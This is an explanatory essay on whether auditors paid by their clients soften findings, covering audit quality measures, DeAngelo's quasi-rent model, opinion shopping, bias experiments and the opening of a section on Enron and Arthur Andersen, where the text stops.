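# Do auditors paid by the companies they audit soften their findings? Evidence from Enron, non-audit fees and rotation, and what it means for AI audits

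## How client-paid audits work and how auditor independence is measured

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts prepared by a company's managers and gives an opinion on whether those accounts present the company's finances fairly. The auditor tests a sample of the entries and the estimates behind them, asks for corrections where it finds errors, and signs a short report containing its opinion, which the company publishes with the accounts. Shareholders, lenders and potential investors rely on this report because they cannot inspect the books themselves, and the managers may want the year to look better than it was.

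Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to matter to someone who relies on them (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Audit Quality*). Some risk of missing such an error remains because checking every transaction would cost too much. Auditing standards don't set a number for that risk, but 5 percent is a common rule of thumb.

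In the United States, a listed company's audit committee, a group of non-executive directors, appoints the auditor, agrees the fee and supervises the work. Many companies then ask shareholders to ratify the appointment. In Britain and much of Europe, shareholders vote on the appointment itself, usually of a candidate put forward by the board. In both systems the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The auditor reports to shareholders on how managers have performed, but its income comes from the company those managers run, and only a committee of part-time directors sits between the auditor and the managers.

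### How the arrangement entered American law

Congress adopted this model from existing business practice in 1933, after the stock market crash. The bill that became the Securities Act, which governs the sale of new shares and bonds to the public, at first left auditing to government employees. Fritz (2012), in a history for the SEC Historical Society, notes that early drafts called for an audit only where the agency in charge doubted a company's filing. Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, then told the Senate banking committee that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits, and that private accountants knew these businesses and could examine them more cheaply than the government. Carter answered "Our conscience" when Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

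Historians disagree about how carefully the senators considered using government auditors. Fritz says they considered it at length, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later said the same. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, read the transcripts and got the opposite impression. The chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony, and senators repeated questions that Carter had already answered. Nobody had worked out the government alternative either. Registration fees were supposed to fund it, and Wiesen reckoned they would have paid for only very limited audits.

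The hearings focused on competence and cost. Wiesen notes that they hardly addressed independence, even though with federal auditors, companies would no longer have paid their auditors directly. A year later Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told the committee of a hope that accountants would one day hold federal licences and report to stockholders instead of directors. The chairman replied that the committee had enough to deal with. The auditee-pays model has lasted a long time in American law, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the legislators who adopted it never seriously compared it with anything else.

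### Independence, and the two halves of audit quality

The SEC wants auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance, and *Audit and non-audit fees and capital market perceptions of auditor independence* (Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon, 2009) starts from this distinction. Auditors are independent in fact if their ties to the client do not affect their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe this. An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. An old friend of the finance director may still report every error, while an auditor with no visible tie may let errors pass in the hope of keeping the account.

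Independence in fact is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it from what auditors do or, less directly, from what later happens to the accounts. Kizirian and Sargsyan (2016), in *The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment*, argue that the inference weakens with each step away from the auditor's own behaviour, because more outside factors affect what is being measured.

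Most of this research starts from a definition of audit quality that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981: the chance that an auditor both finds a problem in the client's accounts and reports it. As a formula:

audit quality = P(auditor finds the problem) × P(auditor reports it, once found)

Suppose an auditor finds 80 percent of material problems and reports 90 percent of those it finds. Its quality is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If fear of losing the client lowers the reporting rate to 60 percent, quality drops to 48 percent, though the auditor is as good at finding problems as before.

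Inexperience mainly threatens the first factor. According to Wiesen, the SEC found in the McKesson & Robbins case of the late 1930s that the profession did not require auditors to physically inspect a client's inventory or to write to its debtors to confirm what they owed. A fully independent auditor could follow those rules and still fail to notice that recorded goods did not exist. Being paid by the client mainly threatens the second factor, because an auditor who finds an inflated figure must raise it with people who can influence whether the audit firm gets next year's work.

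DeAngelo measured independence by whether auditors report the problems they find, and Kizirian and Sargsyan object that this is too narrow. Early in an audit, the auditor judges how risky the client is and how large an error must be before it counts, and those judgements determine how much testing follows. An auditor who wants to please the client can rate the risk a little low, do a cheaper audit, and never come across the awkward figure. The auditor may do this without noticing, through motivated reasoning, the tendency to process evidence in favour of the conclusion one prefers. The objection seems right, because researchers who study only how auditors handle problems they have found could mistake auditors who avoid finding problems for independent ones.

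### Discretionary accruals

When an auditor finds an error and managers correct it before publication, outsiders see only the corrected figures. In some fields researchers can check an audit by repeating the measurement. In a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, a second team returned to the same factories to do this (a backcheck). Repeating the audit of a large company would be far more expensive, so most studies of financial auditing rely on indirect signs.

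The most common of these signs is based on the gap between profit and cash. A company that ships goods in December and collects payment in March records the sale in December, and one that buys a machine spreads the cost over the machine's life. Accountants call such differences accruals, and many of them depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Managers who want to report higher profits can skew these estimates. Researchers therefore predict the normal accruals for a company of its kind and treat the rest, called discretionary accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation that the auditor let through.

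The usual tool is the modified Jones model, which Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, write in this form:

TA = α₀ + α₁ PPE + α₂ (ΔREV − ΔREC) + ε

TA is total accruals, or profit minus cash flow from operations. PPE is the gross value of property, plant and equipment, on which depreciation depends. ΔREV is the change in revenue from the previous year, and ΔREC is the change in receivables, the money customers owe. The model subtracts ΔREC from ΔREV because managers can inflate sales on credit. Researchers divide every amount by the company's total assets at the start of the year so that large and small companies are comparable. They then estimate the three α coefficients by regression across companies in the same industry and year. The remainder, ε, is the company's discretionary accruals.

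Take an invented company with assets of 1,000 at the start of the year (all amounts in millions of dollars). It reports a profit of 60 and a cash flow of 100, so its total accruals are −40, or −0.04 of assets. It owns plant and equipment worth 600, its revenue rose by 100 and its receivables by 40. Suppose that the regression for its industry gave α₀ = −0.02, α₁ = −0.08 and α₂ = 0.05. Normal accruals are then:

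−0.02 − (0.08 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.06) = −0.065

The figure is negative mainly because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. Discretionary accruals are −0.04 − (−0.065) = 0.025 of assets, or 25 million. On this reading, 25 million of the 60 million in profit comes from estimates that the model does not explain.

Remainders vary widely among ordinary companies, so the invented company's 2.5 percent of assets is less damning than it looks. Fiechter and Wallmeier ran the regression on 149,219 company-years of US data from 1987 to 2022, and the middle half of the remainders fell between −3.5 and +4.6 percent of assets.

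The open textbook chapter *Earnings management* measures the problem by repeating part of a well-known 1995 test. It takes 1,000 companies, picks one year at random for each, and checks how often the model flags that year as inflated. With the modified Jones model, the test raised false alarms 10.6 percent of the time instead of the expected 5 percent, possibly in part because the simple version of the test understates its margin of error. The chapter then adds fake profits of known size. When these were below 10 percent of assets, the models generally caught well under half the cases. For the company above, 10 percent of assets would be 100 million, more than its entire profit.

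Researchers still use the measure because averaging over thousands of companies removes much of this random noise, but averaging doesn't remove bias. Fiechter and Wallmeier show mathematically that profitable companies tend to have high discretionary accruals even without manipulation. Fast-growing companies do too, because they need more inventory and extend more credit to new customers. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh warn in *The effects of firm growth* that standard Jones-type models can misclassify this as manipulation. Researchers therefore add controls for cash flow or profitability, but Fiechter and Wallmeier show that the right control depends on how a study chose its suspect companies, and that a wrong one can bias the result.

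### Going-concern opinions, restatements and narrowly met targets

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders, so an auditor's willingness to issue one is a fairly direct test of its independence. Kizirian and Sargsyan rate this kind of evidence above accruals and restatements because it records the auditor's decision rather than the client's. However, it covers only companies in financial distress, so it cannot show how auditors treat a healthy company that overstates its results in a good year. An auditor that warns too readily will also look independent when it is only cautious.

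Restatements are corrections of accounts that a company has already published. If the error was material, the auditor signed off on figures that were wrong. In a survey by Christensen et al. (2016), auditors and investors agreed that restatements may be the most readily available signal of a poor audit. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) tested 14 common measures against the accusations made about auditors in 141 SEC enforcement cases and 153 investor lawsuits. Restatements performed best, predicting all six of the most frequent accusations, including lack of independence. This is good support for using restatements as a measure, but it is weakened by the possibility that a restatement may itself attract regulators and lawyers. The lawsuits in the sample also all ended in settlements, so no court established whether their accusations were true.

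Restatements leave out errors that nobody discovers, so a company that has never restated may have clean books or an auditor who keeps quiet. Discovery is also not random. Dechow et al. (2011) point out that the SEC may prefer to pursue cases in which the share price fell sharply, because the losses are easier to identify, and that samples of lawsuits and restatements have their own selection problems.

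A correct opinion does not prove that the auditor did any work. Doxey and colleagues, who define audit quality as accuracy, discuss an auditor who does nothing and signs a clean report on accounts that happen to be right. By their standard, this audit is as good as a thorough one. They reply that such an auditor would be caught over time, so quality should still be measured by accuracy across many audits. Regulators prefer to inspect the work itself, and the two measures can give very different pictures of the same market. Doxey and colleagues find that material restatement rates in the United States have stayed low since 2007 relative to the 5 percent rule of thumb, while the head of the country's audit inspectorate called a 46 percent rate of deficient inspections "unacceptably high".

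Inspection findings would also be an attractive measure for researchers, but inspectors examine only some of each firm's audits. Aobdia used such findings and had 3,997 company-years to study.

Researchers also count companies that only just reach a target, such as a profit slightly above zero or earnings that match analysts' forecasts to the cent. Far more companies report tiny profits than tiny losses, which suggests that some managers adjust the figures to reach the target. Roychowdhury notes in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* that researchers have since had limited success in finding further evidence that companies manage earnings to avoid losses. Some companies earn a small profit honestly. Others reach the target by real actions, such as offering discounts in December to bring sales forward, which leave no false entry in the books for an auditor to challenge.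 Tests of the measure also conflict. Companies with profits just above zero were more likely to have deficient audits in Aobdia's data, but companies with small profits were less likely to have auditors accused of the common failings in the enforcement and lawsuit data of Rajgopal and colleagues.

Researchers sometimes use audit fees as a measure too, but these are even harder to interpret. A high fee can mean that the audit took more hours, that the auditor charged extra for a risky client, or that the auditor has come to rely too much on the income.

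### Investor reactions

None of these signs captures independence in appearance. For that, researchers look at share prices. If investors trust a company's profit figures, good news about profit should move the price a lot; if they suspect the auditor, it should move the price less. The size of this response is the earnings response coefficient. In simplified form, researchers estimate:

R = b₀ + b₁E + b₂(E × X) + other factors

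R is the share's return minus the market's return, E is the earnings news divided by the company's market value, and X is a feature of the auditor that might worry investors, such as its dependence on one client. A negative b₂ means investors give less weight to earnings news from companies where X is high. With b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −1, earnings news worth 1 percent of market value raises the price by 3 percent when X is zero and by 2 percent when X is one.

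The method measures what investors believe about an auditor, and they can be wrong in either direction. Share prices also respond less to some companies' profits for reasons unrelated to auditing, such as volatile returns or one-off losses, so a study has to control for these. Ghosh and colleagues measure returns over a whole year, because investors anticipate much of the news before an earnings announcement and companies often release other information on the same day. A longer period captures more of the reaction to earnings, but the returns also reflect more of the year's other events.

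### Why the choice of auditor confuses the evidence

Even with a perfect measure, it would be hard to tell whether fees cause softer audits, because companies choose their auditors and what else to buy from them. Suppose companies that pay their auditor large consulting fees restate their accounts more often. The fees may have softened the audits, or the companies may have been in the middle of mergers, which created both a need for advice and more opportunities for error. Selection can also hide a real effect. If cautious auditors turn away the riskiest companies, the clients they keep will have cleaner accounts even if the audits are lenient.

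Kizirian and Sargsyan describe a case in which an audit firm installs a new accounting system for a client, and its auditors then rate the risk of error lower. The lower rating could reflect favouritism towards a paying client or a correct judgement that the new system makes fewer mistakes. To tell these apart, they check whether auditors also lower their risk ratings when the client has bought services unrelated to its accounts.

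Study designs vary in how well they account for differences between companies, and simple correlation is the weakest. A researcher might compare companies with high and low consulting fees, using regression to adjust for size, industry, debt and other recorded traits. Regression cannot adjust for traits that no database records, such as the finance director's honesty.

Matched comparison is somewhat better. The researcher pairs each company being studied with a similar one and often compares changes over time instead of levels. If discretionary accruals fall from 4 to 3 percent of assets in one group and from 4 to 3.5 percent in the matched group, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, half a percentage point. *Cyber-security Incidents and Audit Quality* (Rosati et al., 2020) used this design to study audits after data breaches, measuring accruals, small profits,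 going-concern opinions and restatements. Researchers can still match companies only on observable characteristics, and the method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the audit arrangement, rather than the companies themselves. A government may order companies to replace their auditors after a fixed number of years, or an audit firm may collapse and force all its clients to find another, as Arthur Andersen did after the Enron scandal. This removes much of the selection problem but creates a different one, because governments tend to change audit rules after scandals, when they are also tightening other rules and auditors are already more cautious.

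A randomised trial is the strongest design for establishing cause. A lottery decides which companies get the new arrangement, so with enough companies the two groups differ at the start only by chance, even in traits nobody recorded. The Gujarat trial worked this way. Such trials are rare, and a result about factory emissions may not carry over to corporate accounts, where a problem is often a matter of judgement rather than a physical measurement. Even a randomised trial could easily show no difference between two groups of auditors who behave quite differently if its measure misses most manipulation.

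## How the hope of keeping a client can soften an audit

Linda DeAngelo, whose definition of audit quality most researchers use, published two papers in 1981 about what an auditor stands to lose by upsetting a client. One explains why managers can pressure an auditor even in a competitive market. The other, *Auditor size and audit quality*, argues that large audit firms have more reason than small ones to resist that pressure. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), Simunic and Stein set out the steps of both arguments and objected to several.

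### Why an existing client is valuable

An auditor new to a company has to learn how it records sales, which estimates matter and whom to ask. Much of that knowledge carries over, so the same audit costs less in later years. Audit firms bidding for a new client expect these savings, and competition pushes them to charge less for the first year than the work costs, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers the loss through later fees that exceed its costs. DeAngelo calls this later excess a quasi-rent, and the auditor earns it only while it keeps the client.

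Suppose that an audit costs the audit firm $160,000 in the first year, including $60,000 to learn the company's business, and $100,000 a year after that. Any audit firm expects to keep the client for five years. Ignoring interest, a firm breaks even if it charges $120,000 in the first year and $110,000 in each of the next four. It loses $40,000 in the first year and earns it back at $10,000 a year. The company has no reason to leave over the $10,000 it pays above the yearly cost, because a rival would also have to learn the business and would charge $120,000 in its first year.

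This auditor makes no unusual profit over the five years. But after the first year it would lose $40,000 if the client left, and the client's managers know it. The auditor has already paid for the discount by then, so if it looks only ahead, it will ignore that loss and consider the quasi-rent still to come. A rule against low first-year fees would therefore not remove this pressure, because the incumbent would still have a cost advantage over rivals and the managers could still threaten to replace it.

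Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had yet shown that learning saves auditors much money. Researchers have since measured first-year discounts in Italy. These discounts fit the theory, but audit firms may also bid low because they hope to sell the client consulting work later.

### Other clients as a bond

An auditor who gives way to one client takes a risk with all the others. If the concession comes to light, other clients may leave, because an auditor with a name for giving way adds little credibility to their accounts. DeAngelo treats the quasi-rents from those other clients as a "collateral bond", money that the firm forfeits if someone catches it. In simplified form, an auditor who cares only about money gives way when:

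d × Q > p × (s × B + D)

The left side is the expected loss from standing firm. Q is the quasi-rent from the client in dispute, and d is how much a refusal raises the chance that this client leaves. The right side is the expected cost of giving way. p is the chance that the concession comes to light, B is the total quasi-rent from the firm's other clients, s is the share of B that the firm would then lose, and D is legal damages and fines.

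Suppose every client is worth $40,000 in quasi-rents, as in the example above, and a refusal raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. Refusing then costs the auditor $20,000 on average. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is 5 percent, leaving damages out for now.

| Who decides | Other clients at stake | Share lost if caught | Expected cost of giving way | Expected cost of standing firm |
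|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10 | 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Large firm | 1,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Large firm whose clients hardly react | 1,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| One office of a large firm, thinking only of itself | 12 | 50% | $12,000 | $20,000 |

The small firm gives way and the large firm refuses, although both are equally greedy. With these numbers, a firm needs more than 20 other clients before refusing is more profitable than giving way. A likely legal claim of $200,000 would add $10,000 to the small firm's expected cost of giving way, leaving it indifferent between giving way and refusing.

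DeAngelo's conclusion depends heavily on s, the share of a firm's clients that would leave after a scandal. If s is only 1 percent, even a large firm's expected losses no longer outweigh the benefit of keeping one client by softening its audit. Arthur Andersen's loss of clients after Enron is the best-known evidence on how clients react.

The decision also depends on who inside the firm makes it, because a local office keeps most of the income from its clients while the whole firm bears the damage from a scandal. A partner who thinks only of the local office may therefore act like the owner of a small firm. Large firms try to prevent this by sharing profits across offices and setting firm-wide rules on which clients to accept.

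A large bond gives an auditor a reason to report problems, but Simunic and Stein found it less clear why it would make the auditor better at finding them, which is the other half of audit quality. They also doubted that the early tests settled anything. If large firms did better audits, clients should have paid more for them. A 1980 study of 397 American audits found no such premium, but a 1984 study of 136 Australian companies did. When 51 American companies switched between large and small audit firms, share prices moved in the expected direction, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Selection is a problem here too, because honest managers who want investors to believe them have a reason to hire a famous auditor.

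### Do auditors go easy on important clients?

Later researchers asked whether auditors at the large firms treat their most valuable clients more gently. The formula doesn't predict the answer, because an important client has a large Q, which gives the auditor a reason to give way, but a failed audit of a famous company also brings larger lawsuits and more publicity. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, note that a claim for a 10 percent fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five largest audit firms.

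They studied 6,747 American companies that those firms audited in 1996, and used the letterhead on each audit report to identify the local office responsible. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the combined sales of the companies the firm audited. Within a local office, the average client accounted for about 8 percent.

The first test covered 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, of which 224 received a going-concern opinion. Auditors were, if anything, stricter with important clients. A client whose share of the office was ten percentage points higher had about 13 percent higher odds of receiving this opinion, enough to raise a 9.2 percent chance to about 10.2 percent. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The second test, of 4,952 companies, gave a clearer result. Clients with a share ten percentage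 points higher had discretionary accruals that were smaller by about 0.4 percent of assets, whether those accruals raised or lowered earnings. The average size was 8.7 percent of assets.

To measure a client's importance, Reynolds and Francis used the logarithm of its sales as a stand-in for its audit fee, and logarithms shrink differences. A company with sales of $1 billion counts only one and a half times as much as one with sales of $10 million. A client's measured share therefore depends mostly on how many clients the office has, so the result may partly reflect strictness in small offices. The findings held when they dropped the very smallest and largest offices from the warnings test, but this only partly resolves the problem. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the draft to the SEC as evidence that dependence on fees did not make auditors lenient.

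Australian companies had to publish their audit fees, so researchers could directly measure how much an auditor depended on a client. *Auditor independence and fee dependence* (Craswell, Stokes and Laughton, 2002) tested whether auditors who relied more on a client were less likely to qualify its accounts, meaning to state a reservation about them in the audit report. It found no effect, whether dependence was measured across the national firm or within the local office. According to Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), Li (2009) found that auditors reported more strictly on clients that were large relative to the office, which supports the American result.

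Evidence from China suggests that this strictness depends on the surrounding law. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, studied individual auditors and counted modified opinions, meaning any report other than a clean one. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to clients that were more important to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to issue them to such clients. The reversal fits the formula if auditors became more likely to be caught and faced worse consequences when they were. Other changes in the Chinese market could also explain the reversal, but it is hard to explain if auditors never respond to a client's value.

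All these results except the accruals test rest on published opinions, which regulators and lawyers can read. Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, used the adjustments that auditors make to a client's draft accounts before publication, which outsiders don't see. In their data on Chinese audit partners, more important clients got lower-quality audits. Auditors may well be stricter in their published opinions than in private negotiations over the figures, in which case studies of opinions would understate the problem.

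### Firing strict auditors and shopping for lenient ones

Managers' pressure on an auditor works only if they are willing to replace one who resists. Eric Lohwasser found that companies whose profits fell just short of analysts' forecasts were more likely to fire their auditors (Colorado State University, *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors*, 2023). A small accounting adjustment would have closed the gap for many of these companies, and managers could easily blame an auditor who blocked it.

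Krishnan (1994), whose work Reynolds and Francis cite, found that companies were likely to switch auditors after a going-concern opinion. Krishnan and Stephens (1995) found that companies that switched did not get a better report from the new auditor. DeFond and Subramanyam (1998) found that auditors had been conservative about the accruals of companies that later switched, and that these companies had some success finding a less conservative replacement.

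Comparing a company's reports before and after it switches auditors can hide successful opinion shopping. Suppose a troubled company's old auditor would certainly have issued a second warning, while the new one had a 70 percent chance of doing so. The switch helped the company, even though most companies in its position would still receive a warning. A company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor that it would otherwise have replaced. A better test compares the report a company received with the one it would have received had it made the opposite choice. Lennox (2000) estimated this for British companies and concluded that they did shop successfully. Feng Chen and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion about individual audit partners in China. Nobody can observe the report a company avoided, however, so both conclusions depend on how accurately the models predict it.

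Only about 5 percent of American companies change auditors each year, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. Switching is expensive, so many threats to leave may be empty. But the rate would also be low if threats usually worked, because a company has no need to replace an auditor who has given in.

Strict auditors may lose business from companies they have never criticised. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of larger American listed companies have also had to report on internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch accounting errors. In *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2022) examined how audit offices grew after issuing adverse opinions on these controls, excluding the clients that received them. Adverse opinions were associated with 2.8 percent lower growth in the number of clients and 4.2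 percent lower fees, according to Colorado State University, where Cowle teaches.

The 2019 draft of Cowle and Rowe's *Don't make me look bad* used 4,996 office-years from 2004 to 2016. The sample covered 885 offices of 358 audit firms, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. In the draft, each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2 percent lower client growth and 6.1 percent lower fee growth the following year. For the average office, which had 13 clients, that meant about a third of a client fewer. The effect was larger when the criticised company was large or the weakness severe, and it disappeared after two years. The published estimate is higher than the draft's for clients and lower for fees, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

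Other causes are possible. An office that issues many adverse opinions may serve a region where companies are struggling, and struggling companies merge or disappear. Cowle and Rowe adjusted for location, year and changes in the remaining clients' size and profits, which partly addresses this concern. They also followed companies that had received clean control opinions but left offices that had issued adverse ones. These companies tended to move to offices that issued fewer adverse opinions, and the offices they left ended up with less risky clients. If this is typical, the riskiest companies, which most need a strict auditor, gradually move to more lenient ones.

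This complicates DeAngelo's argument. The risk of losing other clients keeps an auditor honest only if those clients leave when they learn that the auditor gave way. Cowle and Rowe found that clients avoided auditors who had refused to give way. Both reactions seem to occur, because research that Cowle and Rowe cite shows that audit offices also lose local market share after a client announces a restatement. An auditor can therefore lose business either by reporting a problem or by missing one, but the loss from reporting is certain to come soon, and many missed problems never come to light.

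In a 2018 lawsuit, a former senior manager at the audit firm PwC alleged that a partner had ruled out an adverse opinion on a client's internal controls because the firm would not have been "market competitive". If true, the partner was making the calculation that DeAngelo's model describes.

### The case for unconscious bias

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that bias usually enters while auditors are still working out what they think, and that auditors don't notice it. They thought audits rarely go wrong the way DeAngelo described, with an auditor who knows which figure is right and decides whether to insist on it.

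One of their examples was Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain that filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years. Investors who sued said the partner in charge was eager for business after missing out on extra profit-sharing for selling too few of the firm's services. A jury found the firm liable. The case fits either explanation, since a partner with that motive might knowingly ignore problems or sincerely come to trust a good customer.

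Experiments separate the two explanations better. Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the documents from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They assigned each participant to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side and asked them to predict what a neutral judge had awarded. The predictions stayed private and couldn't influence the judge, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Participants on the plaintiff's side still predicted much higher awards than those on the defendant's side.

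The researchers then tried to remove the bias. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants expected their opponents to fall for it but thought they would not. The bias shrank substantially only when participants read the papers before learning which side they were on, which suggests that having a side changes how people read the evidence.

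An auditor knows who the client is before opening the books, and accounting standards leave room for judgement, so a reading that suits the client is often defensible. The auditor also knows the managers whom a bad report would hurt, but doesn't know which investors would lose money from a lenient one. Problems often grow slowly, and an auditor who accepted a small irregularity last year may see little new in a slightly larger one. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual, unnoticed compromise "moral seduction".

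### Experiments with auditors and with paid volunteers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest audit firms, who had five years' experience on average. Each read five short cases in which a company had chosen an aggressive accounting treatment and the rules gave no clear answer. In one case, a retailer had counted three-year and lifetime membership fees as income in the year it received them. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them to check the company.

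Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also gave valuations somewhat more favourable to it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Asking auditors to work out their own figure before seeing the company's made no significant difference either.

Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the experiment did little to encourage bias. The client was imaginary, no fee was at stake and nobody had to justify their answers. The auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", so they had reason to be on guard. On the other hand, an adviser to an investor might reasonably hold a company to a stricter standard than an auditor would. The auditors were asked only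 whether the accounting followed the rules, but some of the gap could still come from their ideas about the two jobs.

Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors, tested where the bias came from. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents gave public advice on the price and then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

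In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gain, and some could earn up to $10 in future business if the client was pleased. The last group comes closest to an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

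The hope of future business seems to have affected what agents told their clients. Of the agents hoping for future business, 17 percent simply endorsed the client's valuation, compared with 50 percent of those on a fixed fee. About 56 percent urged the client to ask for an even better price, compared with about 28 percent of those on a fixed fee, though each group had fewer than 20 people. The form of payment had no significant effect on private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee gave biased estimates, though they gained nothing from the bias and could lose $3 by it.

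Agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the last experiment, 57 percent of agents bet their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25 percent were right.

### Small stakes and second reviewers

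The volunteers in these experiments played for a few dollars, while a real auditor who approves false accounts risks a career, a lawsuit or prison. Moore and colleagues call the lack of any threat of punishment perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real audits. But they argue that real auditors face pressures in both directions, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these cancelled out and left judgements unbiased. The pressure to please a client is also immediate, while punishment is distant and uncertain.

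This reply is fair, but it doesn't establish whether auditors become more lenient or stricter overall. Reynolds and Francis found that auditors tended to be stricter with important clients, plausibly because they feared lawsuits. Before giving a neutral estimate, the volunteers also had to act as advocates for one side, which auditors are never supposed to do. The experiment with professional auditors avoided this problem and found a much smaller effect.

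Another objection is that auditors don't work alone. A second partner usually reviews an important audit, and American audit firms have long inspected one another's work through peer review. Some evidence suggests that such oversight helps. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

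But a reviewer from the same firm shares its interest in keeping the client, and reads a file the original team put together. If the team rated a risk too low and tested too little, the file won't show what the team missed. A reviewer from another firm has no interest in keeping the client but sees the same file. The lawsuit experiments suggest that review would work best if the reviewer saw the raw evidence before learning what the team or the client had concluded.

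### What penalties can and cannot change

In DeAngelo's model, a regulator can stop auditors from giving way to clients by making discovery more likely or punishment heavier. In the first row of the table, raising the chance of discovery from 5 to 10 percent increases the small firm's expected cost from $10,000 to $20,000, and any further increase makes honesty more profitable. Sarbanes-Oxley followed this approach by increasing the criminal penalties for accounting fraud.

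An auditor who sincerely believes a figure is acceptable doesn't make this comparison, because there seems to be nothing to discover. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein therefore urged the SEC to eliminate the conflicts of interest themselves instead of pursuing better training and stronger sanctions.

Penalties probably work less well against unconscious bias than against deliberate concessions, but there is no good reason to think that they do nothing. They fall on audit firms as well as on individuals, so a firm's leaders can respond by requiring a second opinion on difficult estimates, setting larger samples or dropping a risky client, even if the auditors on the job don't notice their own bias. Reynolds and Francis cite work by Basu and colleagues (2000) that found more conservative auditing in periods when auditors faced greater legal liability, and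 the Chinese reversal after 2000 fits that pattern.

The studies of client importance cannot show how much unconscious bias remains, because they only compare important clients with less important ones. Reynolds and Francis acknowledge that their design assumes auditors are objective towards the smaller clients. If auditors slightly favour every company that hires them, as the experiment with professionals suggests, both groups benefit equally and comparing them does not reveal the bias.

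The experiments also suggest that changing how auditors are paid may not be enough, since agents on a fixed fee were biased towards the person they worked for. When Moore and colleagues varied the relationship instead, agents who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for agents who sat beside theirs. But with only 56 agents, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

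## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the discipline of reputation and liability

Experiments on auditor bias do not show how auditors behave when millions of dollars and their own firm's survival are at stake. Both were at stake for Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, when it audited Enron. Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Congress and prosecutors later obtained many of Andersen's internal emails and notes, which show in unusual detail what an auditor knew when it approved a client's accounts.

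### What Andersen earned and what it knew

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). About $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Department of Justice's later Supreme Court brief in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* puts the total at $58 million. Andersen also carried out internal audits for Enron, which are checks a company normally runs on itself, and Enron called the whole package "an integrated audit".

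Much of the trouble came from special purpose entities, separate partnerships that Enron used to hold assets and debts. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), Enron could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it and kept an investment of at least 3 percent of its assets at risk. Some of Enron's entities did not meet even these conditions. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran two of the partnerships that traded with Enron and made at least $30 million from them.

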